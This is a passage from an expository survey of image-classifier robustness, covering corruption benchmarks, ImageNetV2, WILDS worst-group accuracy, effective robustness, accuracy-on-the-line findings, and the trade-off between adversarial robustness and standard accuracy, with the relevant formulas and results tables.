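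$$\text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

The relative mCE is the average over the 15 corruption types. A hypothetical example with one corruption type shows how the two scores can differ.

| Network | Error, unaltered | Average error, corrupted | Added error | CE | Relative CE |
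|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45% | 75% | 30 points | 100% | 100% |
| Older network | 35% | 65% | 30 points | 87% | 100% |
| Newer network | 25% | 55% | 30 points | 73% | 100% |

All three networks lose 30 points of accuracy under corruption. The newer network has a much lower corruption error than the older one, but only because its standard accuracy is higher.

Hendrycks and Dietterich found something close to this in real networks. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, error on unaltered photographs fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mCE from 100% to 76.7%. Relative mCE did not improve, and if anything got slightly worse. Standard accuracy doesn't explain every difference, though. ResNet-18 has a higher error than VGG-19 on unaltered photographs (30.2% against 27.6%) but a lower mCE (84.7% against 88.9%), so corruption must have added fewer errors for ResNet-18.

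Relative mCE should be reported with standard accuracy. A classifier that always answers "dog" has a relative mCE of zero, because no corruption changes its answer. Averages over corruption types can also hide a weakness. ResNet-50 makes 57% as many errors as AlexNet under brightness changes, but 89% as many under frosted-glass blur.

ImageNet-C has also become less informative because developers now train large models on web images, which already include plenty of blur and JPEG artefacts. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that most of the 15 corruptions are therefore no longer new to such models, so it is unclear whether high scores reflect better generalisation or just exposure. They designed six distortions meant to be unfamiliar even to web-trained models. These were hard for models of the time, including GPT-4o, but the best models matched or beat the best human observers.

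### A second ImageNet test set

Corruption programs alter existing photographs. A milder test is to collect new ones, as Recht, Roelofs and colleagues at Berkeley did in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They repeated the process that had produced the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they drew on the same photo-sharing site, Flickr, kept to images uploaded in a similar period, and gave paid online workers the original labelling instructions. The resulting test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the original source, and two graduate students labelled them.

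Every network did worse on the new images.

| Network | Original test set | New test set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points |
| CIFAR-10: random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 points |
| ImageNet: best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |

The drop in the best ImageNet network's top-5 accuracy (which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the first five guesses) was equivalent to about five years of progress.

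Recht and colleagues considered three explanations. Bad luck in sampling could account for about one point in either direction, which is far too little. Overfitting to the old test set seemed more plausible, since researchers had spent almost a decade choosing networks by their scores on it. In that case the newest networks should have lost the most, because they came at the end of the longest run of tuning. But the ranking hardly changed, and the better networks generally lost less. Straight lines fitted the results well (accuracies in percent):

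$$\text{CIFAR-10: } \text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.69\,\text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 72.7 \qquad \text{ImageNet: } \text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,\text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2$$

An extra point on the original ImageNet test therefore went with an extra 1.11 points on the new one.

Having ruled out other explanations, Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest images from their pool of candidates. People do about equally well on both sets, so the new images are harder for networks in particular. Small choices in how the collectors cleaned the data changed standard accuracy by ten points, which casts doubt on the practice of quoting it to a tenth of a point.

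### The worst group

ImageNetV2 was meant to resemble the original. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, collected ten data sets in which the shift is one that a deployed system would actually meet. In some, the test data come from places absent from the training data. A tumour detector sees tissue from a new hospital, for instance, or a wildlife classifier sees photographs from new camera traps. In others, the test data contain familiar groups, and the question is how the classifier does on the group it handles worst. The score is then worst-group accuracy:

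$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g \ \frac{1}{n_g}\,\#\{i \text{ in group } g : f(x_i) = y_i\}$$

where $n_g$ is the number of test inputs in group $g$. If a classifier is right on 95% of 900 comments from one group and 50% of 100 comments from another, its average accuracy is 90.5% and its worst-group accuracy is 50%. The minimum runs over groups of real inputs. Robust accuracy takes the worst case separately for each input, over altered versions of it, so a classifier can do well on one measure and terribly on the other.

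Results for networks with ordinary training show how far apart the figures can be.

| Task | Comparison | Without the shift | With the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | All comments, then the worst group | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Tumours in tissue images | Familiar hospitals, then a new one | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Land use in satellite images | Worst region, with and without recent images in training | 48.6% | 32.3% |

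The groups in the first row depend on whether a comment mentions one of eight identities, such as "Muslim" or "female", and on whether it is toxic. The classifier is 92.2% accurate overall but barely better than random guessing on one of these groups.

The last row isolates the effect of the shift better than the others. Accuracy can drop between two test sets because the classifier was trained on different data, or just because the second set is harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of wheat fields, where heads of wheat are harder to count if farmers plant more densely, whatever the training data. To separate the two causes, they trained a second satellite network on a mixture that included recent images and tested both networks on recent images. Both networks faced the same test difficulty, so the 16-point gap comes from the shift. Testers often can't do this, because it takes a lot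 of labelled data from the new source.

Training methods designed for distribution shifts had limited benefit. Group DRO, which trains a network to reduce its loss on the group where that loss is largest, raised worst-group accuracy on toxic comments from 56.0% to 70.0%, but it did worse than ordinary training on each of the other nine data sets.

For WILDS, Koh and colleagues chose data sets where distribution shift caused a large drop in accuracy, and left out several where the drop was small, including driving scenes from different locations. WILDS therefore can't be used to estimate how often a shift seriously reduces accuracy.

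### Effective robustness

Developers who announce a "more robust" network often mean that it scores higher on a shifted test set. But the ImageNetV2 results show that almost any network with higher standard accuracy will do that. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore subtract the score that standard accuracy predicts. Let $\text{acc}_1(f)$ be a network's standard accuracy and $\text{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy under shift. Let $\beta(x)$ be the accuracy under shift that ordinary networks with standard accuracy $x$ typically reach. The effective robustness of $f$ is

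$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Taori and colleagues estimate $\beta$ by fitting a line, on transformed axes, to the accuracies of networks not specially trained for robustness. Recht and colleagues' simpler line for ImageNet is enough for an invented example.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy under shift | 61% | 68% |
| Prediction from the line | 57.5% | 68.6% |
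| Effective robustness | +3.5 points | −0.6 points |

Network B gets more of the shifted images right, so it is the better choice for someone who has to label them. Network A is more interesting to a researcher because it does better on those images than ordinary networks with the same standard accuracy. Something in its design or training seems to make it more robust to the shift.

Effective robustness, $\rho$, can make a bad training method look good when it is the only measure used. Suppose that developers made A by applying a new training method to B, and that effective robustness rose but accuracy under shift fell from 68% to 61%. Taori and colleagues call the change in accuracy under shift relative robustness, $\tau$, which here is −7 points. They consider a method useful only if both $\rho$ and $\tau$ are positive.

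They applied this to 204 ImageNet networks in 213 test conditions. Most methods that were said to improve robustness provided little or no effective robustness on natural shifts. The main exception was training on much larger and more varied data, but the gains were small and unreliable. On ImageNetV2, one network trained with 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points, compared with the 8.6 predicted by the line. Another network trained on the same extra images fell slightly below the line.

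Accuracy under artificial corruption was also a poor predictor of effective robustness. Among networks with special training or extra data, the correlation between average accuracy under corruption and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relation. Accuracy under some individual corruptions, such as blur and brightness, predicted it better than the average did, but training on those corruptions gave no substantial effective robustness on new data sets.

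### Why the results fall near a line

Measuring effective robustness requires a dependable line to compare models against. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how far the pattern extends, using more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data, after applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to both, the function that randomized smoothing uses to convert a vote share into a radius. The function stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a percentage point is harder to gain.

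On these axes, the models lay very close to straight lines. The usual measure of fit, $R^2$, is 1 when every point is on the line. It was 0.997 for CIFAR-10 plotted against a second replication of its test set, 0.996 for ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. The CIFAR-10 lines held for both modern neural networks and old methods such as nearest neighbours. Training for longer, or on more data from the same source, moved a model along the line.

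Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why this could happen. Take two classes of points, each a round Gaussian cloud with spread $\sigma$, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ in a space of $d$ dimensions. A linear classifier separates them with a flat boundary through the origin. If $\theta$ is the direction at right angles to that boundary, with length 1, the classifier's accuracy is

$$\text{acc} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

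Now let a shift rescale the centres by $\alpha$, rescale the spread by $\gamma$, and push the centres a distance $\beta$ along a random direction $\Delta$ (this $\beta$ is a plain number, unrelated to the prediction above). The new accuracy is

$$\text{acc}' = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha\,\theta\cdot\mu + \beta\,\theta\cdot\Delta}{\gamma\,\sigma}\right)$$

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand. The term $\theta\cdot\Delta$ is therefore close to zero, with a typical size of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, and what remains is

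$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}') \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc})$$

That is a straight line with the same slope for every linear classifier. If the slope is 0.7, a classifier with 80% accuracy falls to about 72%, and one with 99% falls to about 95%.

The same formula shows why robust accuracy doesn't follow the line. The argument assumes that $\Delta$ is independent of the classifier, but an attacker who knows $\theta$ can choose $\Delta = -\theta$. This makes $\theta\cdot\Delta$ equal to −1, so the term that had vanished now lowers accuracy as much as the budget $\beta$ allows. Two classifiers with the same standard accuracy can then have very different robust accuracies, as ordinary and adversarially trained networks do.

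Recent work still finds a relation between standard accuracy and accuracy under shift. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests networks on shifts that grow gradually. Larger networks lost less accuracy in these tests, but they also had higher standard accuracy. When the analysis controlled for standard accuracy, the correlation between size and accuracy under shift was −0.358 in one family of networks. Larger networks in that family did slightly worse than their standard accuracy predicted, so size helped only by raising standard accuracy.

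### Where the line fails

The tumour images in WILDS are a clear exception. Miller and colleagues found that models with about 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. For this task, standard accuracy is almost useless for predicting how well a detector will work elsewhere, and effective robustness has no sensible baseline.

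Simple Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 is another exception, with an $R^2$ of only 0.44. The cloud model may explain why. It predicts a line when the shifted data vary in the same pattern as the original data, apart from scale. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be bright or dark together, but this noise changes each value independently. When Miller and colleagues used noise with the same pattern of variation as the photographs, $R^2$ rose to 0.93.

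The choice of test images can also make the relationship between standard accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift nonlinear. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that networks with lower standard accuracy than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while above that level each additional percentage point of standard accuracy came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. A test set built this way is hard mainly for networks similar to the one used to filter it, and later networks soon scored much higher on ImageNet-A.

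Pretraining, which means first training a network on another large data set, sometimes moves networks to a different line. It did so for the camera traps but not for the satellite images. Miller and colleagues suggest that the variety of viewpoints in ImageNet helps with a new camera trap but not with satellite images, which are all taken from directly above.

In some settings, models with higher standard accuracy have lower accuracy under shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that wrong labels in the training data, combined with many irrelevant input features, can be enough to cause this. They also prove a lower bound on the error of linear classifiers under shift in these conditions.

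#### Images that the average hides

Many researchers had taken the lines as a sign that spurious correlations, patterns that help on familiar data but mislead elsewhere, were uncommon. For example, a wildlife classifier might use daylight to identify bobcats because most of its training photographs of them were taken by day. If such shortcuts were common, the networks that exploited them best should have been more accurate on familiar data and less accurate on shifted data.

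Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, show that this can happen on a large part of a test set while the overall line still slopes upward. In an invented example, network B has higher standard accuracy than network A.

| Part of the shifted test set | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the images | 70% | 65% |
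| The other 40% | 40% | 60% |
| All images | 58% | 63% |

B looks better under shift, yet it does worse on most of the images.

Salaudeen and colleagues looked for such cases by training between 710 and 4,200 models per task and recording which models classified each shifted image or comment correctly. They then searched for the subset on which accuracy had the strongest negative correlation with standard accuracy. For each test set, the table gives the largest subset they found with a correlation of −0.3 or below.

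| Shifted test set | Size | Largest such subset |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Toxic comments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Tumour images, one of two hospitals | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Camera traps | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole set and −0.60 on the subset. The camera-trap subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the bobcats left out of it were centered in the picture and photographed in daylight.

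A search like this is bound to exaggerate the pattern, since it selects the images that show it best. To guard against chance, Salaudeen and colleagues chose each subset using one group of models and checked it on others. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified images had a weak one, so image difficulty alone doesn't explain the negative pattern. But because the check used new models on the same images, it doesn't establish how common such images would be in a fresh sample from another hospital.

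In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which a distribution shift can expose a classifier's reliance on spurious correlations. They prove that when these conditions hold, accuracy on the original data should not have a strong positive correlation with accuracy on the shifted data. Most of the leading benchmarks do show such a correlation. If the argument is right, these benchmarks barely test for reliance on shortcuts, and a network can do well on them while still depending on shortcuts that would fail elsewhere. In a later version of the paper, they recommend building tests around natural interruptions such as a pandemic, which can break patterns that seemed permanent in the training data.

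### Whether adversarial training helps under natural shift

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, which would be easier to justify if it also made networks more accurate on images altered by fog or taken with unfamiliar cameras. Croce and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench on corrupted images (CIFAR-10-C), on Recht and colleagues' new CIFAR-10 images, and on CINIC-10, which has the same ten labels but takes its shifted photographs from ImageNet. Networks with higher robust accuracy tended to have higher ordinary accuracy on all three.

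However, as Croce and colleagues point out, networks with higher robust accuracy often had higher standard accuracy too. Those networks would do better on the new photographs even if adversarial training gave no protection. The evidence from corrupted images is stronger, since adversarially trained networks tended to do significantly better on them than ordinary networks did, particularly if they were trained with ℓ2 changes.

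Taori and colleagues' measure, effective robustness, adjusts for standard accuracy. Across their networks with special training or extra data, robustness to PGD attacks had almost no correlation (−0.05) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs.

Results on video were more favourable to adversarial training. Taori and colleagues used two sets of video clips in which neighbouring frames look nearly the same to people, and scored each network on the frame it handled worst within ten frames of a chosen one. Like robust accuracy, this measures the worst case, but the allowed changes are ones a camera recorded. Adversarially trained networks had clear effective robustness on both sets, but they had lost so much ordinary accuracy that, among ResNet-50 networks, they still did worse on average than networks without adversarial training.

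| Video set | Average effective robustness | Average relative robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | +6.7 points | −8.5 points |
| YTBB-Robust | +4.9 points | −0.7 points |

A user who only wanted correct labels for video frames should therefore have picked the ordinary network, at least among the networks of 2020.

The strongest evidence for adversarial training in these results comes from ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. One adversarially trained network, which also had a component for removing noise from its internal signals, gained on both measures, with an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7. Perhaps small adversarial changes mostly disturb fine texture, and a network that learns to ignore texture has an advantage on paintings. That would also fit the finding that adversarial training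 didn't help on ImageNetV2, where the photographs have ordinary textures, but a single network is weak evidence for this explanation.

A defence can help with milder changes even if it doesn't withstand attacks. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested adversarial logit pairing, a defence that attackers had already broken, on short sequences of slightly altered images. In most sequences, a change such as a tilt builds up from frame to frame, while in the noise sequences each frame is the original photograph with a little fresh noise. To measure stability under these ordinary changes, they counted how often the prediction changed from the previous frame or, for noise, from the original photograph. The defence made predictions substantially steadier.

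## What robust training costs in standard accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered images. RobustBench lists both standard and robust accuracy, and its CIFAR-10 entries at 8/255 show how large this loss once was and how much it has shrunk.

| Network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
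| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

No later network has clearly beaten the 2024 one. The leaderboard still ranked it first in April 2026, although *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Habibi and colleagues reported a higher robust accuracy of 76.63% in September 2026, but images made to fool a different network are enough to lower it to 70.59%.

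The 2024 network's standard accuracy is only 1.10 points below the ordinary network's 94.78%, but that gap doesn't measure how much accuracy it lost to robust training. The 2024 network is also much larger, and it was trained on 300 million synthetic images that the ordinary network wasn't trained on. With ordinary training, the same design and data might have scored well above 94.78%, but nobody seems to have published that figure.

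*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) better isolates how much robust training lowers standard accuracy, because it compares networks of the same design trained on the same data with and without robust training. Each cell below gives standard accuracy and then accuracy under ten steps of PGD. Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of ImageNet's classes.

| Data set and ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Cost in standard accuracy |
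|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.51% / 86.01% | 99.48% / 98.03% | 0.03 points |
| Restricted ImageNet, 0.005 | 93.47% / 7.89% | 90.33% / 82.25% | 3.14 points |
| CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 93.81% / 0.00% | 83.51% / 43.51% | 10.30 points |

Adversarial training barely lowered standard accuracy on MNIST but lowered it substantially on CIFAR-10. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that it can even raise standard accuracy when there are few training images, because the altered images then work as extra training data. The benefit fades as the training set grows, and eventually the adversarially trained network has lower standard accuracy than a normally trained one.

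### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues explain the loss with a small mathematical construction. An input has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $d+1$ features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

The strong feature, $x_1$, gives the right label with probability $p$, say 95%. Suppose the other 10,000 features are weak, with $\eta = 0.03$. Each weak feature has the right sign just 51.2% of the time, but their average has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier built for standard accuracy will rely on that average.

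An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of $2\eta = 0.06$ moves every weak feature towards the wrong label. Their average then centres on $-0.03y$, and its sign is wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore has standard and robust accuracy of 95%.

No cleverer classifier can get 99% on both. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ satisfies

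$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p$ at 0.95, the factor in front of $\delta$ is 19.

| Standard accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

The bound holds because attacked inputs look just like certain ordinary ones. In 5% of unaltered inputs, the strong feature is wrong and the weak features together point to the right label. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy may get only 1% of all inputs wrong, so in these disagreements it must side with the weak features at least four times in five. The attack creates the same kind of disagreement in the 95% of inputs whose strong feature is right. The classifier can't tell the difference, so it sides with the weak features just as often, and now they are wrong. At most a fifth of that 95% survives, which is 19%. (In the remaining 5% of attacked inputs,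 every clue points the wrong way, and a classifier could get those right only by giving up far more standard accuracy.)

The bound applies even to a classifier that knows the distribution exactly, so more data would not help. For a slightly larger $\eta$, Tsipras and colleagues prove that a support vector machine, a common linear classifier, has over 99% standard accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy after ordinary training. Adversarial training brings both to $p$.

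They found a similar pattern in linear classifiers for MNIST digits. Ordinary training gave some weight to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while robust training gave those pixels none. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. As they added more pixels, standard accuracy rose and robustness fell.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack in the construction does not produce proper adversarial examples. The objection has some merit, because nearly all unaltered inputs that look like an attacked one really do have the opposite label. A definition of adversarial risk that excludes attacks that change the true label might therefore not count these failures.

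### How far apart the classes are

Yang and colleagues reply that real images aren't like the construction. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training and test image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances they found. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Data set | Test to training | Training to training | Usual budget |
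|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The last two rows leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. On CIFAR-10, even the closest training images from different classes differ by 54 brightness levels in at least one pixel value. If an attacker moved both images 8 levels towards each other, they would still be 38 levels apart.

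Yang and colleagues call data *r*-separated if inputs from different classes are always at least $2r$ apart. They prove that for such data, some classifier has perfect standard accuracy and perfect robust accuracy for changes of size up to $r$. This classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. An unaltered input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from the others, so a change smaller than $r$ leaves it less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other, and the label stays the same. If the CIFAR-10 measurements held for all such pictures, $r$ would be 0.106, more than three times the usual budget.

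This theorem does not apply to the construction with strong and weak features, because the construction's two classes overlap. The construction's bound also requires an attacker who can move each weak feature by the full distance between the two class averages, whereas the perturbation budgets usually used for images are far smaller than the gaps between classes. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

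That goes beyond what the measurements show. The classifier in the proof needs every possible picture of a cat, and a data set contains only a few thousand. The measurements establish that a new cat photograph is far from the training photographs of dogs. A classifier that copied the label of the nearest training photograph would also need the new one to be close to the training photographs of cats, which the measurements don't establish. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their distances come from samples, and as a proof of concept they built networks that combine high accuracy and robustness on some of the data sets.

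Tsipras and colleagues had allowed for this possibility. They wrote that even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, today's networks may get part of their accuracy from brittle features, and robust training removes that part. So the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because a perfect classifier can exist even if training doesn't find it.

In Yang and colleagues' own experiments, training failed to find it, because much of the robustness and accuracy the network learnt on its training images didn't carry over to new ones. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood the attack on 93.45% of its training images but only 43.51% of the test images. Its standard accuracy was 16 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with a 6-point gap for the ordinary network.

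Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, is a common remedy for this. With TRADES set to weight robustness most heavily, dropout raised standard accuracy from 84.46% to 84.69% and accuracy under attack from 48.58% to 52.32%. With plain adversarial training, it raised standard accuracy by 1.69 points but lowered accuracy under attack by 0.44 points.

### Too little data

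Schmidt and colleagues argued in 2018 that a network that does well only on its training images may have seen too few of them. In their model, which *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) restates, inputs with $d$ features come from two round Gaussian clouds, one for each class. With a suitable amount of noise, a single labelled example is enough for high standard accuracy, but the number needed for high robust accuracy grows roughly like $\sqrt{d}$. Ignoring constants, that is about 55 examples for an input the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph.

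The difference comes from how errors add up. A learner estimates a weight for each feature, and every estimate is a little off. In an ordinary prediction, most of these errors cancel out over thousands of features. An ℓ∞ attacker picks the direction of each change to match the sign of the weight, so every error counts against the classifier. The learner therefore has to get each weight nearly right, which takes more examples.

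This explains low robust accuracy better than it explains lost standard accuracy. To explain the lost standard accuracy, Raghunathan and colleagues devised an artificial problem in which adversarial training overfits, meaning it fits the training examples in a way that fails on new ones. They also proposed robust self-training to improve the trade-off, but a version that used only labelled images did not close the gap when Yang and colleagues tested it.

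The leaderboard supports the idea that data matter. These RobustBench networks all use the WideResNet-28-10 design but differ in their synthetic training images, though also in some details of training.

| Synthetic images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million (2021) | 87.33% | 60.73% |
| 100 million (2021) | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| 20 million, from a better generator (2023) | 92.44% | 67.31% |

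Standard and robust accuracy rise together, and the quality of the images seems to matter more than their number. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) stresses that robust classification depends heavily on the amount of training data.

Recent theory limits how far this explanation applies. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that the worst-case number of examples over all distributions is at most a constant factor larger for robust learning than for ordinary learning. The two clouds are compatible with this result because ordinary learning is exceptionally easy there, which leaves room for robust learning to be harder. On the hardest distributions, ordinary learning already needs about as many examples as robust learning.

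There are also problems in which unlimited data would leave the trade-off in place. In October 2026, Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proved this for Gaussian clouds whose features vary by different amounts. If feature $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\lambda_i$ and the features vary independently, the best classifier gives it a weight of

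$$w_i = \frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i + \tau}$$

where $\tau$ is zero without an attacker and grows with the attacker's ℓ2 budget. Take a loud feature with mean 1 and variance 1, and a quiet one with mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. They are equally informative, and without an attacker the quiet one gets ten times the weight of the loud one. At a budget of about 0.51, $\tau$ is 1, and the quiet feature gets only a fifth of the weight of the loud one. Working out the accuracies gives the following.

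| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best without an attacker | 92% | 1% |
| Best against the attacker | 85% | 69% |

More data can't improve any of these figures, because both classifiers already use the true means and variances. If the two features had the same variance, $\tau$ would shrink both weights by the same factor and the two classifiers would be identical, so robustness wouldn't reduce standard accuracy.

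Kumano also trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to sort images after seeing a few labelled examples. On classes absent from training, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% on Tiny ImageNet and from 78.0% to 74.6% on Caltech-256. The second drop is no larger than the typical variation between runs.

### Too simple a model

Nakkiran blamed the trade-off on classifiers that are too simple. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, summarise the result. For a particular problem, every linear classifier satisfies

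$$\text{robust error} + (\text{standard error})^{\gamma} \ge 1$$

for some positive number $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ were 1/2, a standard error of 1% would force a robust error of at least 90%. A more flexible classifier, with a boundary that can bend, might escape this.

Morris and colleagues, also writing in October 2026, show how much flexibility can achieve. They allow a classifier with two labels to have any boundary at all, and compare the boundary that is best against an attacker with the one that is best for standard accuracy. Within any bounded region, the distance between them is at most

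$$C\sqrt{\varepsilon} \ \text{ if the ordinary boundary may have corners,} \qquad C\varepsilon \ \text{ if it is smooth}$$

so the two boundaries draw together as the budget shrinks. Halving the budget halves the limit for a smooth boundary. For one with corners, the budget has to shrink to a quarter.

This is encouraging, but a long way from practice. The theorem concerns the boundary's position, and even a small shift can reduce accuracy substantially if many inputs lie close to the boundary. The constant $C$ depends on the data and, in the smooth case, grows in proportion to the number of features. For classifiers learnt from samples, the theorem requires a number of examples that grows like $(1/\varepsilon)^{kd}$, with $k$ between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that number has nearly 7,000 digits even with $k = 1.5$.

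Simplicity can't be the whole explanation either. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, however complex, although Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear classifiers. Kumano's robust classifier is likewise the best among classifiers of all kinds. Neither result contradicts the new theorem, which assumes that the data have continuous densities, unlike a strong feature with only two values, and allows the boundary to move by an amount that depends on the budget.

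### Training images that do more harm than good

Part of the loss of standard accuracy may come from how adversarial training treats difficult images. Wang, Ye and colleagues studied CIFAR-10 training images that the network classified correctly but that an attack could make it misclassify with a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening the attack on these images during training raised standard accuracy and left robustness almost unchanged, while weakening it on the other images badly damaged robustness. If this holds more widely, full-strength attacks on borderline images have been lowering standard accuracy and adding very little robustness.

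*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, November 2026) reported a similar result for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images that were hardest for networks to learn. Late in adversarial training, the network's robust accuracy on test images began to fall just as it began to classify these hard images correctly under attack. Its accuracy on the easy training images stayed the same, which suggests that it was memorising the hard ones. Removing the hard images from training raised robust accuracy on the test set. This complicates the case for more data, since some images evidently make robustness worse.

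### The size of the cost across 186 models

RobustBench doesn't show what an ordinary counterpart of each robust model would score. In July 2026, Bunzel compared the 186 models on four RobustBench lists with ordinary models, subtracting a reference accuracy from each robust model's standard accuracy. The reference accuracies include the best, median and top-ten median of ordinary models on Papers with Code's public leaderboards, the accuracy of the best ordinary model up to the year the robust one appeared, and the accuracy of an ordinary model of the same or a similar design.

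The table gives the mean shortfall in percentage points. CIFAR-100 has small pictures like CIFAR-10's, but in 100 classes.

| Test | Models | Mean standard accuracy | Behind the best ordinary model | Behind a matched design | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
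| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |

(Some chart captions in *VanillaBench* contradict its tables. One puts every robust CIFAR-10 model below 64% standard accuracy.)

The accuracy gap between a robust model and the best ordinary model overstates how much robust training lowers standard accuracy. On ImageNet, the best ordinary model is CoCa, an image-text foundation model with 91.0% accuracy, and part of the 17.9-point gap comes from differences in design and training data. The full gap is still useful to someone choosing between the best available models.

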